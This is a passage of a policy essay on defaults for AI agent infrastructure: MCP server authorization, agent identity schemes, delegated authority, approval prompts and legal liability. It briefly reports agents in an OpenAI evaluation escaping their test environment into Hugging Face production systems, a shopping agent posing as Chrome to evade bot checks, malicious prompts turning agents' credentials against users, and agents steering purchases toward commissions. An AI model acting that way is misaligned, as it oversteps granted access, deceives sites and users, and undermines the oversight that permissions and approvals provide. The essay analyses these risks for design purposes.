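The early default has mostly not hardened yet. Wang and colleagues sent each server in their sample two requests, one in the old style and one in the new, on 24 October and again on 24 November. Among the servers that revealed a version, 79.7% responded only to the old protocol in October and 72.9% in November. An earlier study by Sunkavalli, about four weeks after the new version's release, found only three of 188 servers using it. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the difference between their results is not a reliable measure of the pace of adoption.

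Wang and colleagues could directly compare 422 servers that had responded only to the old protocol in October and still revealed a version in November. Only 27 of them (6.4%) had added the new protocol by November. Sixteen of those 27 were under a single web domain, so one operator may account for more than half the upgrades. One month of data is too little for a forecast, but it suggests a rough range. At 6.4% a month, half of the old servers would upgrade within about ten and a half months. Without that one domain, the rate falls to 2.7%, and reaching half would take just over two years.

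Among servers that had used only the old protocol, 62 became unreachable and 27 added the new one. None of the 27 dropped the old protocol, which is sensible while many clients still depend on it. Wang and colleagues likewise advise clients to keep supporting the old greeting if they want to reach most servers. But when each side keeps supporting the old protocol, the other has less reason to upgrade, much as happened with IPv4 and IPv6.

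Some servers are much further behind. In November, 17 of the 523 that accepted the old greeting replied with the November 2024 version, which had no authorization rules. MCP's versioning rules set no date for retiring any of these versions.

All of this measures which version a server uses, not whether it authenticates its callers. A server can support the July revision and still accept requests from anyone, while one on an older version may have good authentication. Slow adoption matters for authentication because a future requirement would have to spread through the same servers.

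### What the twelve-month rule means for later safety changes

Before July the maintainers had no set procedure for removing a feature. They added one way of combining messages in March 2025 and removed it without warning in the next revision, three months later. They also labelled an older method of connecting to remote servers "deprecated" in March 2025, but set no date for removing it. At a meeting in New York in March 2026, large implementers complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt", according to Model Context Protocol's proposal for a new policy.

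Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* now requires at least twelve months between the release that deprecates a feature and the feature's removal. The maintainers plan to publish a revision every six months, starting on 30 March 2027, according to the protocol's roadmap, updated in November. If they deprecate a feature in the first of these revisions, they could remove it in March 2028 at the earliest. Removal is never automatic, and the protocol's register of deprecated features lists none removed under the policy so far.

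The maintainers can shorten the wait to ninety days for an active security risk, but only if someone has published a security advisory or documented real attacks, and if no fix is possible while the feature stays in place. The lack of a login on many servers would hardly qualify, since any operator can add one. The procedure suits a sudden flaw in the protocol much better than a default whose risk builds slowly.

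The new arrangements probably help with planned changes. The main official SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers whose programs still use them. These warnings reach people who never read the specification, though not those who build without an official SDK. The July revision also shows how to tighten a rule gradually. Authorization servers SHOULD now identify themselves in their replies, and the maintainers have announced that they expect to make this a MUST. They could likewise announce in one revision that remote servers handling private data will have to require authorization, then enforce this in a later one. The roadmap includes work on agent identity and delegation, but no such plan.

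Changes that break existing servers have become harder to make. When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) published the draft of the July revision, they wrote of its breaking changes, "We don't intend for that to be the norm." They expect developers who adopt this version to be able to adopt later ones without rewriting the code that manages their connections. New features will often arrive as optional extensions. This is a sensible promise to businesses that rely on MCP, which would have a reason to delay upgrading if they feared another upheaval. But a safeguard that arrives as an extension could end up missing from many servers, as authorization did.

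The policy also has limited reach, because removing a feature from the specification doesn't disable it in existing software. SDK makers may keep supporting it for as long as they like. An old server stops working only when clients stop accepting it, so the real deadline depends more on the companies that make the most popular clients than on the policy.

### How hard the default would be to reverse

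The default of leaving remote servers open looks persistent but not yet hardened. Operators can add logins to their own servers without waiting for others to do the same, and their data is protected as soon as they do. The change is therefore more like adopting HTTPS than adopting BGPsec, a routing protection that works only if every network on the path takes part. Servers with and without logins can also run side by side. But the operators of neglected servers lack a reason to act, and the number of servers that would need repair grows each month.

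The easiest correction would leave the specification unchanged. Kraishan recommends that frameworks accept connections only from the same computer by default, and require authentication unless a developer explicitly turns it off. The operator of a public weather server could still turn it off with one line of code. The makers of a few popular frameworks could introduce these defaults in an ordinary update, and hosting companies could add a sign-in step, as Smithery has.

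Neither measure would reach servers that nobody updates. Pressure on those would have to come from clients, much as large mailbox providers eventually forced senders to authenticate their email. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory lists over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. Anthropic could require authentication for any listed server that handles private data. That would cover only a small fraction of the more than 31,000 active remote servers that Wang and colleagues found in the public registry in October, but it would include many of the ones people use.

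## Choosing defaults for agent identity

A login to a shop's MCP server shows which account a request belongs to, but not whether a person or a program is using the account, which company runs the program, or whether the same program visited a competitor an hour earlier. How much of this the shop can learn depends on whether agents must declare themselves, what their identifiers refer to, how long the identifiers last, and who can revoke them.

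### Must an agent say that it is one?

Amazon's case against Perplexity rests largely on the allegation that Comet's shopping agent identified itself as Google Chrome, "covertly posing as a human customer", and so got past systems meant to stop bots. Amazon also says the agent loaded adverts that no human saw, which it had to filter out at some cost. Chaffer wants users rather than platforms to decide whom an agent acts for, but accepts Amazon's point that agents have to identify themselves. This view leaves open whether they do so through each platform's own system or with credentials that work everywhere.

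Disclosure laws don't settle which default to choose, because they mostly protect people rather than servers. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties took effect in August 2026, requires AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers an agent that telephones a restaurant, but probably not one that fills in an order form, since nobody is at the other end. National rules also differ. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) compares five jurisdictions and warns that an agent that satisfies the EU's transparency rules may still break China's labelling rules.

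Protocols and traffic filters set the default for ordinary web traffic. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, are leading work on a standard for personal agents that deal with businesses, called the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. According to its website, both sides of a conversation state whether a person or an AI is speaking, so the rule also covers the company's own agent. Currently, according to the site, either a company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. Companies then work on detecting agents, and agent makers work on avoiding detection.

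Cloudflare's new default could make that contest worse. Cloudflare (2026) sorts AI traffic into Search, Training and Agent, with Agent covering automated activity "acting in real time on a person's behalf". Site owners can allow each category, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with adverts. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced in July that from 15 September new sites would by default block Agent and Training traffic on pages with adverts and continue to allow Search. The same defaults apply to existing free-plan customers who do not change their settings, according to FutureCIO (2026).

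A publisher that depends on advertising has good reason to block agents, since they don't look at adverts. But Cloudflare's default also puts agents that identify themselves honestly at a disadvantage. Suppose the parent's agent wants to read a review site before it chooses a pencil case. The site will block it if it declares itself, but may let it in if it imitates Chrome. Cloudflare can easily change the setting, but the habits that agent makers form in response might be harder to reverse.

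Agents should probably disclose by default that they are agents. When agents can pass for people, a site has to treat every visitor as a possible agent, so human visitors have to solve CAPTCHAs. There is still a decent argument against disclosure. A shop could refuse declared agents, or charge them more, simply because they are good at comparing prices, and nobody expects customers to announce that a friend helped them choose. I don't expect disclosure to last on sites where it only gets an agent blocked.

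### What should the identifier refer to?

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four of the things "agent identity" can mean. The model is the trained system. The agent is one configuration of that model, with its own instructions and tools. The workload is a particular running copy. A delegated identity records whose authority the program acts under.

The model's name is the least useful of these to a shop. Thousands of differently configured agents can share a model, and the shop usually can't verify which model an agent runs on. Developers publish descriptions of their models, but nothing cryptographically ties these descriptions to the running software. The name might help after something goes wrong, for instance if one version turned out to order too many of each item.

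Web Bot Auth names the provider, meaning the company that runs the agent. It works in three steps:

1. The provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs a short statement with the private key. The statement includes the domain of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The software attaches the signature to the request, along with the address of the key file.
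3. The shop, or more often the traffic filter in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature and the expiry time.

A thief who copied the signed request couldn't use it at another shop, because the domain wouldn't match. The signature doesn't have to cover the contents of the order, though. Cloudflare distinguishes between "verified bots", which their owners direct, and "signed agents", which act for their users. Its first signed agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Block's Goose. Cloudflare gives its own signed browsing service a bot score of 1, the value for traffic that is certainly automated, so a signature makes an agent easier to block as well as to admit.

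Workload identity identifies the running copy of a program. The usual system, SPIFFE, was built for programs inside company networks. When a program starts, a component on the same machine checks facts about it, such as which software package it came from and which account launched it. If these match an approved entry, an issuing service gives the program a certificate that expires soon, often within an hour, and replaces it automatically. Other services check the certificate before they respond. The program doesn't need a password stored in a file, where someone could steal it, and the company can tell thousands of identical copies apart. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the certificate proves a trusted program is connected but does not guarantee what the program will do next. An outside shop also has to trust whoever issued the certificate.

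Many companies don't identify their agents even internally. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. With a shared key, a company can't tell from its logs which agent deleted a file, and cancelling the key stops every agent that uses it.

This is the problem NIST has taken up first. In February 2026 it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November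 about the feedback and the demonstration project NIST now plans.

Otsuka and colleagues want identity for agents designed from first principles because existing systems assume a human user with a stable body and legal standing. Their own survey only partly supports this. It rates workload identity as ready for production and finds the worst gaps in passing authority along a chain of agents. Existing tools look good enough for naming a provider or a running program. The larger limitation of NIST's project is its scope. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, but those are the agents a shop has to deal with.

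### Lasting identifiers or fresh ones?

Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or change with each task. A lasting identifier lets a shop recognise a customer's agent, build trust in it and refuse it after a fraud. It also helps someone who suffers a loss begin to trace who was responsible, which probably deters some abuse.

Suppose 100,000 people use one provider's agents to buy from a shop, and 50 of them are fraudsters. If each customer's agent keeps the same identifier, the shop can ban the 50 as it catches them. If the identifier changes with every order, the shop has to put up with the fraud, turn away all 100,000, or rely on the provider to find the fraudsters.

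If an agent keeps the same identifier everywhere, shops, advertisers and governments can combine their records about its user. The identifier would work like a third-party cookie, except that the user couldn't clear it by changing a browser setting. An agent might handle a person's medical appointments, union business and reading, so the combined record could reveal far more than a browsing history.

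One compromise is to give each customer an identifier that stays the same at each shop but differs between shops, so that two shops can't match their identifiers. The provider can generate it by running a secret key, the customer's account number and the shop's domain through a one-way function. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the October draft of the Meta and Sierra standard. The software uses this approach so that a company "never learns who the person is elsewhere". The provider can still link all the identifiers, so its own record-keeping matters. The protection is also weak for physical goods, since two shops can compare delivery addresses, but it is more useful for browsing, enquiries and digital purchases.

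Copying can defeat any of these identifiers. Anyone with a model's files can run many copies, and Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can enforce one identifier per copy without tying it to particular hardware. The identifiers therefore provide very little information unless the provider is honest.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Sometimes a shop needs to know a fact about the customer but doesn't need their name. Say the order for school supplies includes a craft knife, which the shop may sell only to adults. A verifiable credential, which is a signed digital statement, lets the parent prove only that they are an adult.

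In a common design, the issuer, perhaps a government office or a bank, adds a random number to each fact about the parent, such as name, address, date of birth and "over 18". It then turns each result into a short code, called a hash, from which nobody can work back to the original. The issuer signs the list of codes. To prove age, the parent's wallet software sends the shop the signed list, the fact "over 18" and its random number. The shop recomputes that one code, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature. It can't learn the other facts from their codes. The wallet also signs a fresh challenge from the shop with a key named in the credential, so a copied credential is useless without the key.

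The signed list itself can identify the parent. If the wallet shows the same list to two shops, they can match it as easily as a name. Issuers can avoid this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials, and newer cryptographic methods let the wallet produce a different-looking proof each time. If the shop has to contact the issuer whenever it checks that a credential is still valid, the issuer also learns where the parent shops. A designer who chooses verifiable credentials but leaves these details to the defaults may still end up with a lasting identifier.

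### One order under different designs

Here is what the shop would learn from the agent's identifier under each design. The parent's delivery address and payment details may reveal more.

| Design | What the shop learns | What it can do about fraud | What two shops can link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | Possibly not even that an agent placed the order | Refuse the card or address | Nothing |
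| Provider's signature | Which company runs the agent | Complain to the provider or refuse all its agents | Only that they share a provider |
| Workload identity | Which running program sent the order | Give the provider an exact reference to trace | Orders from that program until its certificate expires |
| Different identifier at each shop | Whether this customer's agent has ordered there before | Ban that customer's agent | Nothing, unless the provider helps |
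| One lasting identifier | The agent's history at every shop that shares records | Ban it and warn other shops | Every order |
| Parent's legal name | Who is responsible | Pursue the parent directly | Every order |
| Credential for age only | That the buyer is an adult | Very little | Nothing, if each proof is fresh |

For this order, a provider's signature and a different identifier at each shop would probably be enough, with proof of age for the knife. If the agent commits fraud, the shop can ban it at once and a court can order the provider to identify the customer, so shops have redress without every shop learning the parent's name. This fails if the provider keeps no records or is outside the court's jurisdiction, so a shop might reasonably ask for more before shipping a $5,000 laptop.

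The Personal Agent Protocol already allows steps of this kind. In an example on its website, a hotel lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the customer signs in, and requires the customer's approval for a booking. Asking for identity only for higher-stakes actions also limits the information collected about people who are just browsing.

Compulsory identification is also harder to enforce for agents than for cars, because a car without number plates is easy to spot, while an agent without an identifier can look like a person. A site that wanted to refuse every unidentified agent would have to ask its human visitors to prove that they were human. A rule aimed at agents could therefore end anonymous browsing for everyone, which is a strong reason to require identification only for particular actions, such as paying or signing a contract, and not for ordinary reading.

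### Who can strike an agent off?

Control over admission is one of the few defaults that could affect who holds power later, and two older internet registries show how such control works in practice.

The domain name system has a single root, coordinated by ICANN, a nonprofit in California. Each ending, such as .com, has one registry. Owners can move a name from one sales company to another, which protects them from a bad seller, but they can't move it to another registry. In 2012 US authorities took over the gambling site Bodog's .com address through the registry in Virginia, although Bodog had registered the name through a Canadian company. ICANN, by contrast, refused Ukraine's request in 2022 to revoke Russia's .ru ending, saying its role was to keep the internet working.

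The system also published too much personal information. For years ICANN required sellers of domain names to make owners' names, addresses and telephone numbers public. This helped investigators and trademark lawyers, but also spammers and stalkers. Sellers did not hide most of this data until 2018, when they faced heavy fines under European privacy law, and copies of the old records still circulate.

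Web certificates spread the power more widely because many organisations can issue them, so a site in a dispute with one issuer can switch to another the same day. Browser makers decide which issuers to trust. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar created hundreds of false certificates, and someone used a false Google certificate to spy on users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and the company went bankrupt that September. In 2017 Google decided to stop trusting Symantec, a much larger issuer, in Chrome, but the removal took more than a year because so many sites needed new certificates first. Browser makers were able to remove the issuer in both cases, but only a handful of companies held that power.

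Web Bot Auth borrows from both systems. Anyone with a domain name can publish a key and start signing, without asking permission from a new registry. But a valid signature doesn't oblige a site to let the agent in, and in practice access may depend on a list kept by a large traffic filter such as Cloudflare. If Cloudflare refused to recognise an agent maker, the maker couldn't get the same access through a rival, because the sites would still be using Cloudflare. Chaffer calls this "bottleneck power" and warns that an agent with perfect credentials and clear permission from its user may still be unable to do its job.

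Under the Personal Agent Protocol, each company publishes a file describing what it offers and chooses which agents to allow. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects most customers to accept the recommended defaults, so control may be less decentralised than it looks. Neely advises businesses to find out who sets those defaults and whether an uncertified agent could still reach them. Shopify publishes the file automatically for all its merchants, so a restriction in its template could exclude an agent from a very large number of shops whose owners had never considered the question. Competition offers some protection for now, because Stripe and Shopify, both partners in the standard, also take part in a rival protocol run by Visa (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*).

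A register needs some power to exclude providers, because it can't protect anyone from a fraudulent provider it can't remove. The certificate system suggests limiting this power by having several issuers, and the domain system suggests letting an agent maker keep its identifier when it changes supplier. A removed provider should also be told why and be able to appeal. These protections matter more when credentials are short-lived. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen key, but they also let a registrar shut out an agent by quietly declining to renew them.

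### Which identity choices would be hard to undo

New standards can still change quickly. Meta and Sierra announced theirs on 6 October 2026, published a draft three days later and released version 1.0 on 13 November, according to the list of posts on Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page. By then it was switched on for everyone who uses Muse, Meta's personal agent. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) checked the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November and found that all four still used version 0.4, which an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't read. Shopify can presumably fix its merchants' files in one update, but each company that writes its own file has to update it separately.

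On the reversal-cost checklist, adding a disclosure label is easy, because old and new software can run together and a site can ignore a label it doesn't understand. Refusing agents that lack the label is much harder, because every honest agent maker has to adopt it first, just as honest senders had to adopt authentication before unauthenticated email could be refused. Early adopters gain little if the label mainly gets them blocked. The operators of a few large traffic filters could force the change by giving labeled agents better access.

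When designers are unsure, giving an agent a different identifier at each shop is the safer default, because a shared identifier is easier to add than to remove. The protocol can add a shared one later for purchases that need it. If it starts with a shared identifier, fraud systems, credit checks and advertising businesses will soon depend on it, and their owners would lose by giving it up. Revising the protocol later also could not undo the combining of records that had already happened.

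The register scores worst because agent makers and sites both have to recognise a replacement, and the first to switch gains nothing until others follow. The few parties able to force a change are also likely to include whoever runs the existing register. Two registers can run side by side only if identifiers from one are valid in the other. A standards group can ensure this in the first version of its standard by letting sites accept identifiers from several issuers and by keeping the registrar's name out of the identifier.

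## Choosing defaults for delegated authority

A shop that knows which company runs an agent still has to find out what the agent's principal allowed it to do. That depends on how the principal delegated authority, how much they delegated, for how long, and whether the agent may delegate it further.

### Borrowed logins and tokens with two names

The simplest way to give an agent authority is to let it use the principal's login. The agent can then do everything the principal can, and the service's records show only the principal. The principal also can't shut the agent out without changing their password or ending their sessions.

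The other design gives the agent a token that names both the user and the agent. OAuth implements part of this design. When a user approves an agent's access to their calendar, the authorization server issues an access token with an expiry time and a list of permissions, called scopes. The calendar server checks the expiry time and scopes before it replies. The agent often also receives a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.

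OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline, which suits agents, but its consent step suits them less. The IETF draft proposal *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this step assumes a person at a browser, whereas one user may have many short-lived agents. It also notes that a malicious prompt can make an agent misuse any credential it holds. Otsuka and colleagues argue that unmodified OAuth pushes developers back towards the borrowed login, with agents replaying the user's token or relying on broad, permanent keys.

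An "on-behalf-of" token identifies the user in one field and the agent in another. To get one, the agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the authorization server, which issues the new token. The service's records can then show that the agent acted on the user's behalf, and the user can cancel the agent's access without losing their own.

### What authenticated delegation adds

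*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way for any outside service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person permitted the action. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The user registers the agent with the company that handles the sign-in. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token, signed by the user, links the two. The delegation token can also contain limits on what the agent may do, an expiry time, and addresses for logs and for checking whether the user has revoked the token.

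Because the limits are optional in this design, a user who writes none may delegate authority without explicit boundaries. Most people won't write their own, so the agent maker's template would in practice determine what they delegate.

South and colleagues recommend limiting which resources an agent can reach, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if someone tricks the agent. Limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", are much harder to enforce. A user could write that the agent may edit one project's folders but not the financial ones. A language model would turn this into formal rules for the user to check, but the translation can introduce errors that the user may miss. The company that handles sign-in could also track the agent across services, so a design that improves accountability may reduce the user's privacy.

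### Four settings

| Setting | Safe default | Convenient default | Cost of the safe default | Cost of the convenient default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Only the resources and actions this task needs | Everything the agent might need, approved once | More consent screens, and a stop whenever the agent needs something unforeseen | A mistaken or hijacked agent can reach far beyond the task |
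| Duration | Ends with the task | Lasts until somebody revokes it | Renewals, which can fail halfway through a long job | Forgotten permissions keep working |
| Passing on | Only with the user's permission, and only in narrower form | Any agent may hand its token to another | An agent can't hire a specialist without asking | The user no longer knows who holds the authority |
| Human approval | Before every consequential action | Never, or once per session | Interruptions, and approvals that nobody reads | Damage before anyone notices |

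Products tend to leave it to customers to narrow an agent's permissions. AGNTCY's identity service, for example, lets an administrator list the tools an agent may use, down to a single email search function. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) calls this standing authority, because it applies to whatever task the agent is doing. AGNTCY is still designing authority tied to one task. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026) proposes that the agent add up the permissions for a whole workflow and ask for them together. That saves the user several interruptions, but the agent then holds permissions for later steps that it may never reach.

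AGNTCY supports its case for narrow authority with an OpenAI evaluation in which agents told to solve a security benchmark escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example is weaker evidence than it appears, because those agents got out through an unknown software flaw, and a permission system can't stop an agent that has found a way around it. Narrow permissions are still worth having because they limit what an agent can do with the credentials it was given.

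Approvals often last longer than users might expect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish a single approval from one that covers a session or longer. MCP servers often don't make that distinction. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 of them and found that authorization was missing, cached or reused in 46.4%. Typically, a user approves access once, and the server stores the approval and then carries out requests from any program that can reach it. The danger is greatest on a shared server, where all the agents can use a permission meant for one.

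OAuth already has a way to record that one agent passed authority to another. The IETF draft *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) would add rules to keep each later agent within limits.

### A trip booked by three agents

Suppose a user asks a personal agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon. The personal agent hires a travel company's agent, which calls a booking agent to buy the ticket.

| Agent | What it may do | Spending limit | May it pass authority on? |
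|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | Read the calendar for May and arrange one trip to Lisbon | $900 | Yes, to travel agents |
| Travel agent | Search for and book flights for 12–16 May | $600 | Yes, for booking only |
| Booking agent | Buy one named flight | $420 | No |

The travel agent receives the free dates but not the calendar itself. At each step, the authorization server compares the requested permissions with those of the agent making the request, and refuses anything broader. The airline receives a token that names the user, the booking agent, and the two agents before it.

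This check doesn't limit total spending. The personal agent could also hire a hotel agent with a limit of $600. Each limit is below $900, but together they allow $1,200. Somebody therefore has to keep a running total or divide the budget in advance. The signed spending mandates in payment protocols are one place to do this.

Suppose the booking agent receives its token at 10:00 and the user cancels the trip at 10:10. If the airline checks only the token's signature and expiry time, a one-hour token will work for another 50 minutes, while a 90-day token will work for almost three months. If the user cancels at a random moment during the token's lifetime, the token will keep working for half that lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes or 45 days. The airline could prevent this by asking the issuer before every sale whether the token is still valid. The issuer would then have to be online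 all the time and, as with identity credentials, would learn about each purchase. Even then, revoking the token wouldn't refund a ticket the agent had already bought.

Short lifetimes can also add up along the chain. If each agent can create a new one-hour token just before its own expires, the booking agent's authority could last nearly three hours. To prevent this, no token should outlast the one it came from.

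One-hour tokens are awkward for long tasks. An agent that watches fares for 90 days would need 2,160 of them. The authorization server can renew them automatically, so that the permission lasts 90 days although each token lasts an hour. This is probably the best default for long tasks, because a cancellation takes effect within an hour and the user doesn't have to keep approving the same thing. The permission still needs an end date, because automatic renewal would otherwise make the access permanent.

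### What A2A hands over

In A2A, one agent hands work to another by sending a message, and the receiving agent opens a task with its own ID and status. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the example of an agent that receives the request "Book me a flight". It marks the task as needing input and asks where the traveller wants to go. After the other agent answers with San Francisco and New York, the receiving agent continues the work, returns its results and marks the task as completed.

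Under A2A, the receiving agent must check whether the caller may use it, but each agent sets its own rules. An A2A message has no standard field for a spending limit or an expiry time. It also has no field for the operation, as AGNTCY points out, so the receiving agent has to infer from prose what the sender wants. A filter between two agents therefore can't easily enforce a rule such as "may search but not buy".

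A2A lets an agent pause its task to ask for authority. If the booking agent pauses to get approval for a purchase, the travel agent can pause its own task and pass the request to the personal agent, which asks the user. The protocol doesn't define what the user's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Ghumare (2026) explains in the guide *A2A v1.0* that developers shouldn't assume an approval given during one pause covers later messages.

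Vendors are filling these gaps in their own ways. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a product, built for an older version of A2A, that looks for a second access token inside the message. Under the current specification, agents are to obtain such credentials through a separate secure channel unless they have agreed otherwise, because putting a token in a message can expose it to every agent along the chain.

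A2A could add standard limits later through its extension system. An agent can announce on its card that it requires a particular extension, so a booking agent could turn away callers that don't send limits. This would be easier to introduce than BGPsec, a routing protection that fails if one network on the path doesn't take part. An airline that checks the $420 limit protects the user even if the travel agent ignored it. Agreeing on a single format is more difficult. If every vendor invents its own, the airline will have to support several or skip the check, and each working integration will make a common format harder to introduce.

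### Do people read approval prompts?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default safe but said it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. In August 2026 the company switched most individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites users' approval of 97% of the prompts as one reason. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

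The developer site Hyrax reports that in a test of 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 (13.6%), while the software blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Adding a prompt for every action would interrupt people very often, and if they caught 13.6% of the commands that the software missed, it would only reduce the share getting through from 11% to about 9.5%.

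Anthropic benefits when its agent runs longer without stopping, so its figures need outside support. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, not significantly lower than among the others. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The heaviest users may hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The participants volunteered and described their own habits, so the exact percentages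 may not apply to other developers, and are even less likely to apply to people who use agents for tasks such as booking holidays.

People may become more lenient the more often they review an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval of code written by GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points as the same reviewers saw more of it, although better code could explain some of the increase. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that a run of approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines. A product therefore shouldn't use such a run to justify widening an agent's permissions.

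The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and traced 105 partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hid what the action would do. For instance, a prompt to run an ordinary-looking setup script doesn't show what the script contains. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to wave through several of the riskiest kinds of action, which suggests people pay more attention when they can see something concrete.

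People also seem to take larger questions more seriously. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans their agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections were presumably matters of taste, but a user can't reject a plan for a sensible reason without having looked at it. A reasonable default is to ask for approval of the plan and again before any irreversible action, describe the effect in plain words, and let software screen the rest. The Lisbon traveller would approve the flight and price once, just before the purchase, and would not be asked about searches.

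Anthropic replaced its approval default with a product update, so this setting is much easier to correct than a missing field in A2A.

### Whose interests does the agent serve?

The travel agent could stay within every limit and still serve the user badly. If it finds suitable flights at $380 and $420, and it earns a commission on the $420 flight, nothing in the token stops it from choosing that one.

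Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect this kind of conflict to be the default. They use "platform agent" to mean an agent that a platform company controls for its own benefit. Search, shopping and social media companies already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI, so their agents are likely to spread first. Such an agent could favour its owner's or paying advertisers' products, and the user would have fewer chances to notice than on a website, where they can see the other options. The agent would also learn the user's habits over the years, which would make leaving it harder than changing search engines.

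Kapoor and colleagues prefer agent advocates, which act only for their users. These would run on the user's own device or in a private cloud, and buyers and sellers would each have their own advocate instead of sharing an intermediary. Advocates would need capable AI models that platforms don't control, affordable computing power, open protocols, and rules to stop platforms from shutting them out.

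The best argument for platform agents is that platforms can offer better security and support. They have experienced engineers, and they see attacks on many customers, so they can fix a problem for everyone at once. The auto mode results give this some support, since a large AI company was able to build a screening system that did far better than its testers. People running their own agents would have to manage keys and updates, and many wouldn't. Kapoor and colleagues accept that platform agents may be more convenient, that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that companies selling advocates could later change sides.

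However, security against outsiders doesn't protect a user from the company that provides it. Keeping the permissions somewhere other than with the agent's maker partly addresses this. A user could then switch agents without setting up every permission again, and could still buy security from a large company. South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run the sign-in service for their own agents, which would be easy for users but would give one company control of both the agent and the record of its authority. A buyer who accepts that arrangement should at least insist on being able to export the permissions and see any commissions the agent earns.

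### Who answers for a delegated act?

If the booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month, the user, the makers of the three agents and the airline can all blame one another. The law of agency, which developed for human representatives, makes principals responsible for acts they authorised. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, it can also bind them to acts they didn't authorise, if a reasonable outsider would have thought they had, so a shop doesn't have to investigate every representative it deals with. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will apply these ideas to AI agents.

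The existing rulings involve simpler situations than the Lisbon booking. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer, and rejected the airline's attempt to treat the chatbot as separate from itself. The same year, a US court let a claim proceed against Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, on the theory that its screening system had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Responsibility can therefore fall on the company that deploys a system or on its supplier. Neither case involved agents from several independent companies hiring each other.

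*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap". Current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether someone validly granted it legal authority or who must pay for any harm it causes. The paper proposes registering each agent to a legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal rules. This would help an injured party find someone to sue, but it would also create another register whose operator could exclude agents.

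A legislature could instead impose strict liability, under which whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes even if they were careful. That would be simpler for victims, but Blycha and colleagues warn that companies would struggle to manage or insure the risk without a reliable way to trace what their agents had done. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after incidents including the one at Hugging Face, may clarify what safeguards a developer owes the public, but it is less likely to settle who pays for a customer's mistaken booking.

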